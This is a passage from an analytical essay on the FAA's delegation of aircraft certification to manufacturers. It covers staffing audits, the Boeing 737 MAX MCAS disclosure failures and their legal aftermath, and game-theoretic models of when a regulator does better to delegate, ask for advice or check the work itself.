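The GAO also described a crash in which certification had failed. In May 1991 a thrust reverser, which helps slow an aircraft after landing, deployed in flight on a Boeing 767 over Thailand, and 223 people died. Investigators found that flight and wind-tunnel tests had not verified the manufacturer's assumptions about deployment at high speed, and that the problem appeared to have received too little attention. The American representative on the investigation thought the FAA had added little value. But Boeing's engineers had missed the danger too, and nobody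 can know whether a more expert FAA would have caught it.

Mead also thought it "unreasonable to expect FAA engineers to review all certification data". The GAO wanted the FAA to define which tasks its staff should always perform, involve its specialists at key points and improve training. The FAA could follow these recommendations and still delegate most of the routine work.

### Was delegation the cause?

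The figures show delegation rising while the FAA's competence lagged, but they do not show how much of the lag delegation caused. More complex aircraft could have caused both by giving designees more to do and making the staff's knowledge outdated. Certification engineers also had to monitor aircraft already in service and help write regulations, which the FAA ranked as higher priorities. An agency could lose experienced people to better-paid jobs in industry even if it delegated nothing.

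A comparison within the FAA gives some support to the idea that delegation can widen the expertise gap. The Academy committee found that the agency lagged behind manufacturers more in design than in flight testing, where their abilities were "more evenly matched". FAA pilots flew new aircraft themselves, so they kept practising the skill they needed to judge the manufacturer's results. But flight testing may be easier for an outsider to master than the design of a particular wing, so the comparison is inconclusive.

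Delegation could also weaken the agency through its budget. In *Maintaining a Strong Federal Aviation Administration* (1989), the Aerospace Industries Association, the manufacturers' trade body, recommended using more designees as a "partial solution to budget constraints", with private industry paying. It also supported incentive pay and better training for FAA staff, and quoted a congressional office's warning that the agency would eventually need more expertise of its own. Both recommendations could be sincere, but designees solve the immediate problem without new public spending. Congress then has less reason to pay for more FAA engineers, because the shortage is not delaying aircraft.

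The right remedy depends on the cause. If lack of practice is the main problem, the FAA could regain skill by taking some work back. If pay and promotion are the main problems, taking work back before fixing them would give it to people who cannot do it well. In either case, the government could have changed many of the conditions that kept the FAA behind, so premise 2 is less a fact about aviation technology than it first appears.

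### Agencies that kept their engineers

The Academy committee thought government could have engineers as good as industry's. It pointed to the Defense Department's nuclear submarine and ballistic missile programmes, which had attracted highly qualified people. Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran the Navy's reactor programme for more than three decades, interviewed recruits himself, and the programme's government engineers closely supervised the contractors' technical work. The committee thought the FAA needed similar conditions, including respected technical leaders, able colleagues, real influence over projects and promotion based on expertise.

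The comparison is encouraging but limited. The Navy was buying the reactors and would operate them, so it could treat technical staff as part of the cost of a weapon it badly wanted. Its engineers also helped create something new, whereas the FAA's engineers review aircraft that someone else has designed and will sell. Congress has to fund the FAA's engineers separately.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American civilian reactors, is a closer match. Its staff check selected accident calculations from an applicant by running their own computer simulations, which is called confirmatory analysis. This gives them practice and directly tests the applicant's work. The commission has to maintain the software and employ people who can use it, which it can afford partly because fees on the companies it regulates cover most of its budget. The FAA requested fee authority in 2007, but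 Congress had not granted it.

The Academy committee proposed something similar for aircraft. At critical points in the design of a wing, for example, a team of experts would ask searching questions and examine a small sample of the data. The committee thought the team could become confident that the aircraft would be airworthy without knowing every drawing and analysis in detail. This would take far less labour than duplicating the manufacturer's work, but the reviewers would have to be very good.

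### From checking designs to checking companies

The FAA moved further from engineering. Under the Organization Designation Authorization system, the company reviews the work of each employee who acts for the FAA, and the agency oversees the company. *FAA Lacks an Effective Staffing Model and Risk-Based Oversight Process* (2015), an audit by the Office of Inspector General at the FAA's parent agency, the Department of Transportation, found that one manufacturer was approving about 90% of the design decisions for its own aircraft.

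The auditors found that the FAA was not overseeing the companies well either. At five of them, about half of the 123 problems that FAA teams recorded in regular audits were minor, such as paperwork errors. One company had put its marketing name on a technical document instead of its official one. Another had left informal notes in a project folder, which took more than a year to resolve. One inspector was responsible for nearly 400 company staff who did work for the FAA, but reviewed only nine of them in a year. A statistically adequate sample would have been almost 60. Across six companies, the FAA had reviewed only 16 of the 411 staff who did this work at suppliers, or 4%.

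The auditors attributed the paperwork findings to poor guidance and a lack of tools for identifying the greatest risks, and the inspector with the small sample cited limited resources and travel. They did not conclude that inspectors no longer knew the technology, though one might expect the same findings in that case, since checking the name on a form takes no technical knowledge. The FAA also did not know whether it had enough people. Its staffing model treated all the companies alike regardless of size and left out the office of about 40 people that oversaw Boeing.

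The DOT Office of Inspector General wanted the FAA to judge whether companies had competent people and sound processes, and to concentrate its own effort on the riskiest areas, such as innovative designs. This is a sensible use of a small staff, but innovative designs demand the most skill from a reviewer, and engineers who spend most of their time auditing companies' procedures will have had little practice reviewing ordinary ones. The FAA agreed with most of the recommendations, and defended the ODA programme on grounds of speed rather than expertise, saying that without it American aircraft production and repair would be "unacceptably delayed".

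### The FAA's staff in 2026

The number of engineers has changed little since then. The inspector general counted about 700 in 2015, and the FAA had 728 in fiscal year 2025, according to Ryan in *FAA Calls For More Safety Inspectors, Engineers*. The agency hired 60 engineers that year and lost 91. It planned to hire 90 in 2026 and expects to have 810 by 2035, an increase of about 11%. Over the same period, the FAA expects its staff to need more expertise in software, automation, artificial intelligence and electric aircraft, according to its *Aviation Safety Oversight and Certification Workforce Plan* (2026).

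The plan also gives evidence that a regulator can recruit experienced people. New employees in the FAA's safety organisation are 46 years old on average, so many must bring long experience from elsewhere. But the FAA competes with private industry for them, and the plan describes relocation and recruitment payments of up to $25,000 for inspectors, not engineers. FAA Administrator Bedford has told Congress that the agency is using relocation incentives and faster hiring procedures to recruit both inspectors and engineers.

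Much less is known about what the staff can do. In a review that Congress requested in 2018, the GAO found that the FAA's safety organisation did not regularly reassess its whole training curriculum, and so could not tell whether it was missing critical skills or subjects such as new technologies. The problem seems to have persisted. In September 2026 the inspector general reported that the FAA's workforce plans did not address gaps in skills, according to Bureaucracy Times' scathing account of the audit, *The FAA Cannot Define Who Keeps You Alive Up There* (2026). The FAA says that it compares employees' competencies with the requirements of their jobs and updates training needs every year. Those procedures may work well, but without published results outsiders cannot tell whether the gap is narrowing.

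Training with industry can help regulators keep up with new technology, but it can also create conflicts of interest. Manufacturers suggested in 1989 that FAA staff attend their training courses. Bureaucracy Times reported that the FAA could not explain to auditors how it manages such conflicts when safety inspectors train with companies they regulate.

Shortages also affect the FAA's oversight of airlines, which is separate from design certification. In March 2026, the Department of Transportation's deputy inspector general told Congress that a third of the inspector posts in the office overseeing United Airlines were vacant. *Oversight of Department of Transportation Programs and Activities* (Behm, 2026) also reports that management turnover in the office overseeing SkyWest had caused a loss of institutional knowledge and delayed the correction of safety violations.

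The FAA was giving Boeing back more authority to certify its own work when the inspector general opened an audit of how the agency oversees manufacturers in November 2026, according to Focal News' *FAA's Oversight of Boeing Under New Scrutiny as Inspector General Opens Audit* (2026). Broderick reported in *FAA Seeks Slight Funding Boost For Modernization And Safety* that the agency's fiscal 2027 budget request would add staff to inspect Boeing and other manufacturers. More inspectors could catch more mistakes in the factory, but they would not replace the engineers the FAA needs to judge a new design.

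## Missing expertise or missing disclosure: the Boeing 737 MAX

A regulator can know less than a manufacturer because its staff cannot understand the technology, or because the manufacturer has not told them about it. The phrase "expertise gap" covers both cases, but they have nearly opposite implications for delegation. If FAA engineers could not understand a new system however carefully Boeing explained it, the agency would have some reason to rely on Boeing's engineers. But if Boeing left out the important part of an explanation they could have understood, the agency should rely on Boeing less, because premise 4, that the firm will faithfully report what it knows, has failed.

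The Boeing 737 MAX shows how hard it can be to tell missing expertise from missing disclosure. A Lion Air MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people, and an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in March 2019, killing 157. Both crashes involved flight-control software that Boeing had made much more powerful during development, and many of the responsible FAA staff did not know about the change. Official inquiries have established fairly well who knew what, but they disagree about why.

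### What the software did

The MAX was a new version of an airliner that the FAA had first certified in 1967. Its engines were heavier and sat in a new position, and in some steep, fast turns the aircraft risked failing the FAA's handling rules. To fix this, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS, which moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down and make the control column feel heavier. MCAS activated only when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up and the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, was unusually high.

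Boeing later extended MCAS to low speeds because flight tests had shown unacceptable behaviour near a stall, according to the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). The FAA had commissioned the review from 28 specialists at the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities. At low speed the air pushes less on the tail, so the stabiliser has to move further to have the same effect. Boeing raised the limit on each MCAS activation from 0.6 degrees of stabiliser movement to 2.5 degrees.

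MCAS relied on only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, so a single faulty sensor could activate it in normal flight. The FAA (2021) listed this first among the safety issues in its review of the aircraft. The second was that MCAS could reset and push the nose down again.

Boeing counted on pilots to stop a false activation. It assumed that they would recognise the problem within one second and respond within another three. MCAS moved the stabiliser by 0.27 degrees per second, so in that time it would move

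0.27 × 4 ≈ 1.1 degrees,

which Boeing thought a pilot could easily correct. At the same rate, MCAS would have reached the original 0.6-degree limit in just over two seconds, before the pilot was even supposed to react. It would take about nine seconds to reach 2.5 degrees. Raising the limit therefore made the aircraft's safety depend much more on how quickly pilots responded.

### Who knew about the change

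Boeing gave the FAA a list of 12 significant changes to the aircraft. MCAS came under the eleventh, "system revisions", according to the *Official Report of the Special Committee* (2020), by five experts the Secretary of Transportation appointed to review aircraft certification. Gates (2021) reported in *Watchdog highlights 'weaknesses' in FAA oversight, urges further reform* that the FAA depends on manufacturers to identify the changes that matter, and that Boeing did not flag MCAS.

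FAA staff knew that MCAS existed, but fewer knew that Boeing had expanded it. In a June 2020 timeline of the certification, the Department of Transportation's inspector general wrote that Boeing "did not submit certification documents to FAA detailing the change" (Department of Transportation OIG, 2020, quoted in American Machinist's *US Investigator Raps Boeing and FAA for 737 MAX Certification*). The FAA's flight-test staff knew about the change anyway, but key certification engineers and the people who decided how much training airline pilots needed told the auditors that they did not. Insurance Journal (2020) reported that the FAA official who approved removing MCAS from the pilots' manuals had not heard about the change either.

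The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing had not updated its certification plans or preliminary safety assessment to cover the low-speed version of MCAS. The description of MCAS was spread across several documents, many of them revisions of paperwork for the previous 737. Boeing kept the detailed hazard analysis in internal files and gave the FAA a summary, too late for the agency to influence the design. The reviewers concluded that FAA engineers could not have learned from the documents Boeing submitted how MCAS was built, which signals it used or how far it could move the stabiliser.

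Delegation also played a part, although the FAA did not delegate the flight controls at the start. It initially kept 58 of the 93 certification plans for its own staff, and the Special Committee stressed that the agency delegated approval of the flight-control system only after several years of design review. But a long review offers little protection if the design changes and the paperwork isn't updated, and the FAA handed over responsibility for the MCAS safety documents without understanding how MCAS had changed.

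### Could the FAA have understood MCAS?

The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had 45 staff, while Boeing's designee unit had about 1,500. Only 24 of the 45 were engineers, six of them senior, and the office assigned two technical staff to each Boeing aircraft programme. Some of its engineers had little experience of key technical aspects of the MAX. After decades of turnover and weak training at the FAA, its staff may have been unable to keep up.

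The Joint Authorities Technical Review partly agreed, but it also saw a problem in the FAA's "inadequate awareness" of MCAS. The reviewers believed that if the technical staff had known the details, they would probably have required an issue paper, a formal document in which the FAA and a manufacturer settle a certification question before approval. MCAS used the stabiliser in a way that the regulations were not written to cover. An issue paper would probably have revealed that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, the surface pilots use to raise and lower the nose. The reviewers also believed that FAA involvement in certifying MCAS would probably have led to a safer design.

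They made these judgements after two crashes, when everyone knew where to look. Their own work does suggest, though, that outsiders could understand MCAS. They met for only four weeks in total and spent two weeks on Boeing's records, yet they found several doubtful steps in the safety case. For example, Boeing had to show that the probability of a hazardous MCAS failure was no more than one in ten million. It included a one-in-a-thousand probability that the aircraft would be in a particular part of its flight range, so the system itself had to achieve only one in 10,000:

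1/1,000 × 1/10,000 = 1/10,000,000.

The reviewers thought engineers should use the one-in-a-thousand figure to choose test flights, not to meet a reliability target. Noticing this takes expertise, but government engineers who had never worked on the MAX had enough. That counts against Downer's claim that outside regulators can't make informed judgements because they lack tacit knowledge.

Still, telling the FAA more might not have been enough. Its flight-test staff knew that Boeing had expanded MCAS, but this did not prompt the agency to re-examine the system. The agency's response to the Lion Air crash is more troubling. Nine days after the accident, it issued an emergency directive on how crews should handle a runaway stabiliser but let the MAX keep flying. That December, an FAA analysis estimated that the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if Boeing did not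 fix the problem. The Ethiopian Airlines crash followed in March. By then the agency knew enough to see a serious danger, but it had misjudged how much time it had to act.

### Did Boeing mean to mislead the FAA?

The Special Committee found "good faith compliance efforts" by both Boeing and the FAA. But it called its approach "collaborative, not investigatory", and its job was not to find fault, so it was unlikely to uncover deception. The Joint Authorities Technical Review described fragmented documents and poor communication without judging anyone's motives.

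Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure were much harsher in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). They received an estimated 600,000 pages of records and conducted two dozen official interviews. They blamed a lack of transparency by Boeing's management and "regulatory capture" at the FAA, and described a plan at Boeing to downplay MCAS. Boeing wanted pilots of the older 737 to need only computer-based training for the MAX, and according to notes from a 2013 meeting, emphasising MCAS as a new function could mean more certification and training work. This is good evidence that Boeing wanted to avoid scrutiny, but it doesn't show that the people involved knew MCAS was dangerous and hid it.

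The Justice Department made the narrower allegation that two Boeing employees had intentionally misled the FAA about the changes to MCAS, and in January 2021 it charged the company with conspiracy to defraud the United States, according to the Fifth Circuit's *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026). Boeing admitted responsibility in an agreement that postponed prosecution, but it pleaded not guilty at an arraignment in January 2023, according to the Justice Department. The charge is compatible with the Special Committee's finding, since two employees can deceive a regulator while most of their colleagues follow the rules. In March 2022 a jury acquitted Boeing's former chief technical pilot, the only person prosecutors charged over the MAX.

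In May 2024 the department said that Boeing had breached the agreement by failing to run an adequate programme to prevent and detect fraud. Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the deal that December. The department then agreed not to prosecute, partly because a jury might acquit the company, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. O'Connor dismissed the case on 6 November 2025. According to Fortune (2025), Boeing agreed to pay or invest another $1.1 billion in fines, compensation and safety measures, and it could choose its own compliance consultant instead of having an independent monitor.

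O'Connor wrote that the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability" but that he had no authority to reject it, Insurance Journal (2026) reported. The victims' families appealed, but the Fifth Circuit ruled against them on 31 March 2026 and refused in May to rehear the case (Curley, 2026, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*). Boeing's 2021 admission remains on the record, but no jury has weighed the evidence against the company.

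### What might have prevented the crashes

Fuller disclosure would most clearly have helped with the pilots' manuals. An official needs no expertise in flight control to see that pilots should know about software that can repeatedly push the nose down. But a better-informed crew would still have had to counteract a system that one bad sensor could trigger, so the Fifth Circuit oversimplified when it attributed the crashes to pilots' unfamiliarity with the changes to MCAS. The Ethiopian crash also came four months after the FAA's emergency directive.

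More expertise would have helped most with the four-second assumption. Boeing did not have to hide this assumption, because it came from the FAA's own guidance. The Joint Authorities Technical Review could find no studies supporting the guidance, and traced the three-second reaction time to an era when crews constantly monitored the autopilot. FAA research on private pilots had found that some took many seconds, or even minutes, to recognise and respond to a malfunction. A NASA study of airline pilots also found reaction times much longer than the guidance assumed. The FAA had the relevant knowledge in its research reports, but its certification staff included very few human-factors specialists who could apply it.

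Disclosure mattered here too. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure described a simulator test in which a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to a false MCAS activation, and called the result "catastrophic". The committee found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA about the test. An FAA specialist who doubted the four-second figure would have had a much stronger case knowing that result.

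Designees with more independence from Boeing could have passed such information on. The House investigators documented several cases in which designees did not share important safety information with the FAA. In some of these cases, the designees had raised concerns inside Boeing. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found signs of "undue pressure" on designees, and procedures that discouraged them from talking to the agency. Designees had to try to resolve technical questions within Boeing's unit first, and had to give the unit a summary of any conversation they had with the FAA. Downer expected serious doubts about a design to reach the FAA through its contact with designees, but that informal channel failed on the MAX.

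Pressure can also distort a test even when everyone knows what to look for. After the crashes, the FAA used a simulator to measure how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure. Investigators for the Senate Commerce Committee concluded that Boeing had "inappropriately influenced" these tests. By then the FAA knew about MCAS and was examining it closely, so a lack of disclosure or expertise was not the obvious problem.

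None of these remedies deals directly with the rules for modified aircraft. The FAA examined what Boeing had changed on the 737 and whatever those changes affected. The angle-of-attack sensors were the same as on the previous model, so the process did not require a new review of them, and an engineer who followed the rules carefully could still miss that the sensors now controlled a much more powerful system.

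Premise 1, that the firm knows more, also needs qualifying. The House investigators concluded that the MAX's chief project engineer had approved MCAS without fully understanding it. Together, Boeing's employees knew far more about the system than the FAA did, but the person making a decision did not necessarily know what a colleague had learned in a simulator. A regulator that delegates to a company relies on the company to bring that knowledge together.

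Of the three remedies, disclosure would probably have helped the most during certification. More expertise at the FAA would have made it work better, because a skilled engineer can notice that a safety assessment leaves out how far a control surface moves, and ask. Few of the failures show that Boeing needed to do the approving itself. The Joint Authorities Technical Review nevertheless wrote that "the extent of delegation does not in itself compromise safety", provided that FAA engagement and oversight are adequate. It found that they were not adequate for MCAS. The Special Committee called delegation "appropriate and effective" and warned against dismantling it.

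### The new law and Boeing's approval powers

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. It requires manufacturers of airliners to give the FAA safety-critical information, including how a system that acts on the flight controls without a pilot's command can fail, a description that closely fits MCAS. The law also bars the FAA from delegating the review of a safety assessment until the agency has checked the assessment's assumptions about human behaviour. It gives the agency a say in who becomes a designee, prohibits managers from interfering with designees' work, and authorises money for more specialists.

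In 2021 the Department of Transportation OIG reported that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash, and that the structure of Boeing's designee unit did not ensure adequate independence. The FAA accepted all 14 of the OIG's recommendations. The two still listed as open concern weaknesses that the MAX exposed. They call for the FAA to update the rule for modified aircraft and to set clearer procedures for its group that evaluates pilot training.

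The 2020 law also created an expert panel to examine the safety culture of companies with designee units. It reported in February 2024, a few weeks after the door-plug accident, and found a disconnect between Boeing's senior managers and other employees on safety. Boeing had reorganised its designee unit, which reduced the opportunities for retaliation, but the panel thought managers could still punish designees through pay and furlough decisions.

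In 2019, the FAA took over from Boeing the job of issuing airworthiness certificates for individual MAX aircraft, and in 2022 it did the same for the 787 because of production faults. This could catch mistakes in the factory, but it would not have caught the flaw in MCAS, which was part of the approved design. Boeing kept its wider authority to act for the FAA, which the agency renewed for three years from June 2025.

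That September, the FAA (2025) announced that Boeing could again issue certificates for some MAX and 787 aircraft, alternating weeks with government inspectors. This allowed a comparison between the two, which the FAA had not offered when it expanded delegation in 2005. After eight months of data, the FAA (2026) said it had seen "comparable production quality findings" whether Boeing or the agency issued the certificates. The announcement contained no figures. Boeing also knew the agency was watching, so the result may not predict how the company will behave once the comparison ends. On 20 July 2026, Boeing regained the power to issue certificates for all new MAX and 787 aircraft. As Airways noted, the decision does not cover approval of the designs.

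## When it pays to rely on a better-informed party: the formal models

Boeing knew more about the MAX than the FAA did, but it wanted something slightly different, an aircraft that 737 pilots could fly without costly retraining. Economists have long studied this mix of better knowledge and different aims, mostly to work out when a boss should leave a decision to a subordinate who knows more. In some of their models, the boss does better by handing over the decision, even though the subordinate will make it partly to serve his own aims. But the result also depends on how far their aims differ and how hard it would be for the boss to find out the truth herself.

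### Guessing, delegating and asking

Crawford and Sobel (1982) set out the basic model in *Strategic Information Transmission*. Ottaviani (2000) worked through a simple numerical case in *The Economics of Advice*, with funding from Britain's financial regulator. He was writing about investors and their advisers, but the same calculations apply to a regulator and a manufacturer.

Suppose an agency has to decide how many hours an aircraft part may fly before an inspection. The right answer, x, lies between 0 and 1, where 1 stands for 10,000 hours, and the agency considers every value in that range equally likely. The manufacturer knows x exactly, but it wants the higher figure x + b because inspections cost its customers money. The *bias*, b, is the difference between the firm's preferred decision and the regulator's. The agency's loss is the square of its error, so doubling the error quadruples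 the loss.

If the agency ignores the manufacturer, it should pick the middle of the range, 5,000 hours. Its average loss is then

∫₀¹ (x − ½)² dx = 1/12 ≈ 0.083.

If the agency lets the manufacturer decide, the figure is always too high by the manufacturer's bias, b, and the agency's loss is b². With a bias of 0.1, every part flies 1,000 hours too long and the loss is 0.010, about an eighth of the loss from guessing. Delegation is better than guessing as long as b² is less than 1/12, which means a bias below about 0.289.

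The agency could also ask the manufacturer for x and then decide for itself. But if it believed whatever it heard, the manufacturer would report x + 0.1 and get exactly the figure it wanted, so the agency has no reason to believe a precise answer. Sobel and Crawford proved that the manufacturer will in effect reveal only which of several ranges contains the truth. (Their proof contained errors, which Kono and Kandori (2021) corrected, but the theorem stands.)

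With a bias of 0.1 there can be two ranges. Call the boundary between them y. The agency responds to each report with the middle of that range, y/2 or (1 + y)/2. A manufacturer whose true figure is exactly y wants y + 0.1, and it must be indifferent between the two responses, so y + 0.1 has to lie halfway between them:

y + 0.1 = (1 + 2y)/4, so y = 0.3.

The manufacturer therefore reports "below 3,000 hours" or "above 3,000 hours", and the agency sets the figure at 1,500 or 6,500 accordingly. The agency can believe these reports because lying would give the manufacturer a figure further from the one it wants. If the right figure is 2,500 hours, for example, the manufacturer would like 3,500, which is closer to 1,500 than to 6,500.

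In general, each range must be wider than the one below it by 4b. Three ranges would not fit when b is 0.1, since even if the lowest had almost no width the others would need 0.4 and 0.8. With N ranges, the agency's average loss is

1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3,

which comes to 0.031 for two ranges and a bias of 0.1. Once the bias reaches 0.25, not even two ranges fit, and the manufacturer's advice is worthless. These figures are also the best the agency can hope for. As Wolitzky (2024) explains in *Lecture 4*, part of an MIT course, there is always another equilibrium in which the manufacturer says nothing useful and the agency ignores it.

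The agency's expected loss is thus three times as large under advice as under delegation, although with advice it keeps the final decision. Dessein (2002) showed in *Authority and Communication in Organizations* that, well beyond this simple case, a boss does better to delegate than to ask for advice as long as the conflict of interest is not too large relative to her uncertainty. Alonso (2009), in *Shared Control and Strategic Communication*, points out that advice becomes more informative as the two sides' aims converge, yet that is exactly when the boss should delegate instead. With a bias of only 0.01, the expected loss under the best possible advice is 33 times that under delegation. An agency that keeps the decision will always correct for the manufacturer's bias. The manufacturer blurs its reports because it expects that correction, and delegation removes this reason to blur them.

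An agency that takes a manufacturer's reports literally has delegated without meaning to. It can even do worse than that. Ottaviani considers a firm that cannot tell whether it is dealing with a trusting official or a sceptical one. If it thinks the odds are even, it exaggerates by 2b instead of b, because the sceptics will discount what it says. A trusting official then loses four times as much as under open delegation, while a sceptic who knows the bias can subtract the exaggeration and recover the truth. (This assumes that the firm can report figures beyond the top of the scale.)

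### Does opacity favour delegation?

With a bias of 0.3, the agency's loss is 0.090 if it delegates and 0.083 if it guesses, so it should not let the manufacturer decide. Now suppose the part is a new kind, and the right interval could be anything up to 20,000 hours. The agency's errors when it guesses are twice as large on average, so its loss from guessing is four times as large, 0.333. Its loss from delegating is still 0.090, because the manufacturer still knows the right interval and still adds 3,000 hours. Delegation is now the better choice because the agency knows less. This is the formal basis for the claim that opaque technology favours delegation.

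| Agency's average loss | Guess | Ask for advice | Delegate | Delegate up to a limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias 0.1 | 0.083 | 0.031 | 0.010 | 0.009 |
| Bias 0.3 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.090 | 0.054 |
| Bias 0.3, twice the uncertainty | 0.333 | 0.173 | 0.090 | 0.072 |

The last column comes from a result by the economist Bengt Holmström, which Ottaviani applies to this case. The agency lets the manufacturer choose any figure up to a limit, set below the top of the range by the manufacturer's bias, b. With a bias of 0.3 and the original range, the limit is 7,000 hours and the loss is b² − (4/3)b³, or 0.054. The limit only matters when the true figure is high, because it then stops the manufacturer from choosing an even higher one. To set the limit, the agency needs to know the manufacturer's bias but nothing more about the part. So even a regulator that knows hardly anything about a product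 should not usually let the manufacturer choose without a limit.

The claim about opacity also depends on the maker's own knowledge, which the simple model takes to be perfect. Ottaviani relaxes this by supposing that the better-informed party is right with probability t and otherwise has a random figure, without knowing which. Delegation then costs

(1 − t²)/12 + b².

If a manufacturer with a bias of 0.1 is right half the time, delegating to it produces an expected loss of 0.073, only slightly less than guessing. If it is right three times in ten, the loss rises to 0.086 and the regulator does better by guessing. With a wider range of possible answers, delegation beats guessing when b < 0.289 × t × the width of the range, where b is the manufacturer's bias and t is its chance of being right. Doubling the regulator's uncertainty about a technology therefore does not strengthen the case for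 delegation if the manufacturer's chance of being right also halves.

Bias could also grow, because a more complicated aircraft costs more to develop and a late certificate costs its manufacturer more. If the bias is always 0.3 of the range of possible answers, doubling the range from 1 to 2 doubles the bias too, and the expected loss is 0.36 from delegating and 0.333 from guessing. Delegation is then worse than guessing however opaque the technology is. Dessein compares the size of the conflict with the size of the uncertainty, and both may change when a technology gets harder to understand.

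### What checking is worth

In the models above, the agency cannot find out x for itself. Suppose that it can, by running its own tests, at a cost c measured in the same units as its losses. It then sets the right interval and loses only c. Checking is therefore better than delegating whenever

c < b².

This inequality gives a meaning to the "acceptable cost" in premise 2. With a bias of 0.1, the agency should accept a cost of up to 0.010 to learn the truth. With a bias of 0.3, it should accept up to nine times as much, or slightly less if guessing would lead to a smaller loss than delegating. Officials therefore cannot say that catching up would cost too much until they have judged how far the firm's aims differ from theirs. That judgment concerns premise 4, the firm's good faith, and officials cannot make it just by knowing how technical the product is.

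The agency's uncertainty does not appear in the inequality. A wider range of possible answers makes guessing worse, but it does not affect the choice between checking and delegating unless it also makes checking more expensive. It often does, since a new kind of part may need new test equipment and people trained to use it. But someone still has to estimate that cost, because the agency's uncertainty doesn't show how large it is.

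Checking may also take less work than repeating the manufacturer's tests, because some statements come with proof. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes a family of models in which the informed side can withhold evidence but cannot lie. The agency can then assume the worst about anything missing, which gives a manufacturer with good results a reason to disclose them. This only works if the agency knows what the file should contain. The FAA could not have asked for Boeing's ten-second simulator result, for example, if it did not know about the test, as was apparently the case.

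A second informed party can help even when nobody can prove anything. Wolitzky gives an example in which two advisers both know the truth, and the decision-maker threatens to do something they both dislike if their reports disagree. Honesty is then an equilibrium, because neither adviser gains by being the only one to lie. He warns that the assumptions are not necessarily realistic. Two designees at the same company could agree on a story. An intermediary can also help. In *Transfer of Authority within Bureaucracy*, a junior official's advice reaches a minister through a senior official who is biased in the opposite direction, and for some levels of disagreement the minister does better this way than by delegating.

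### When one kind of error is much worse

Squared error assigns the same loss to an inspection that comes too early as to one that comes equally too late. For an aircraft part, a late inspection can cause a crash. Suppose that errors on the high side are ten times as harmful to the public as equal errors on the low side. An agency that has to guess would then choose about 2,400 hours instead of 5,000, and its average loss would be 0.192. Delegation always errs on the high side, so its loss is now 10b². It beats guessing only if the bias is below 0.139, roughly half the old limit. If high errors are a hundred times as harmful, the limit falls to about 0.05.

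The same change makes checking more valuable, since the agency should now pay up to 10b² to learn the truth. A manufacturer that also fears crashes may have a smaller bias to begin with, and people who defend delegation by pointing to aligned interests are in effect saying that b is close to zero. But the more catastrophic a failure would be, the closer to zero b has to be for their argument to hold.

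The inspection example also has premise 5 built in, because somebody always sets an interval and the part flies. An agency that could ground the part would compare delegation with the loss from doing without the product, which may be large for an airliner's engine and small for the fourth drug of its type.

### Who really decides

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A boss with formal authority can always overrule a subordinate, but if she knows much less than he does and their aims are not too far apart, she will approve what he proposes because anything she picked herself might be worse. The FAA was in this position when it certified light aircraft on the manufacturers' word.

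In this model, acquiring knowledge takes effort. Suppose the regulator's favourite project is worth 1 to her and the firm's favourite is worth 0.6 to her on average. The firm has an 80% chance of finding out what the projects are worth. If the regulator has the final say but learns nothing, she can expect 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. If she learns, she gets 1, so her expertise is worth 0.52. If she has delegated the decision, her expertise helps only in the 20% of cases in which the firm has learned nothing and will take her advice, so it is worth 0.20, less than half as much. Firms also work harder to learn when nobody can overrule them, which further reduces the value of her expertise. This is one possible reason for the decline in the FAA's engineering.

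If an agency loses its skill at checking products, delegating to the firm can look right even when it is a bad choice. Suppose the agency's loss is 0.012 if it checks a product itself and 0.010 if it delegates to a firm with a bias of 0.1. The agency delegates, its engineers get out of practice, and the loss from checking rises to 0.030. Competition then pushes the firm's bias up to 0.15, which raises the loss from delegating to 0.0225. Delegating still gives the smaller loss, but an agency that had kept its engineers in practice could now check the product itself with about half that loss.

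Aghion and Tirole, writing mainly about companies, see advantages in delegating decisions. A subordinate who expects to be overruled puts less effort into finding good projects. He may also tell his boss less, because a better-informed boss is more likely to reject the subordinate's preferred project. This second point is a serious argument for delegation in regulation. Boeing had a reason of this kind to play down MCAS. The point about effort matters less, since a manufacturer has to understand its product well to build it at all. But it may not look hard enough for faults, and delegation doesn't fix that. In Ottaviani's version, a firm that pays for its own research does less of it than would be best for both sides, because it ignores what the regulator would gain.

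An overloaded or hurried boss also approves more without checking. In Aghion and Tirole's model of urgency, the boss weighs the profit lost through delay against the chance of finding a problem, and if a product will soon be obsolete, she checks it only briefly or not at all. Regulators are in much the same position when they have a queue of applications and a manufacturer has a delivery date to meet, though most of the profit from hurrying goes to the manufacturer.

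Aghion and Tirole favour delegating decisions that matter little to the boss, on which she can trust the subordinate, or that are too innovative for her to have much experience. This advice does not settle the case of a new safety-critical system such as a novel flight-control system, which is innovative but also matters a great deal. The American rule of 1956 for light aircraft gave more weight to importance. Aghion and Tirole also note that a boss may have to keep formal authority if the subordinate could otherwise impose "very bad decisions" on her.

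An uninformed regulator can still make good use of the right to refuse. Aghion and Tirole describe a case in which one possible project would harm the boss and the subordinate can prove which one it is. Even if the boss knows nothing about the projects, she can withhold approval until the subordinate shows that his proposal is not the harmful one. She might still approve a project she would not have chosen, but not a disastrous one. A regulator who puts the burden of proof on the firm does the same thing, and it works only if refusal is a real possibility.

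### Approving what one does not understand

Officials may also approve a product because they are embarrassed to admit they cannot follow the case for it. Hakenes and Schnabel (2013) model this in *Regulatory Capture by Sophistication*, a phrase they credit to the economist Martin Hellwig. He thought regulators were so impressed by banks' risk models that they lost sight of the conflict between bank managers' interests and the public's.

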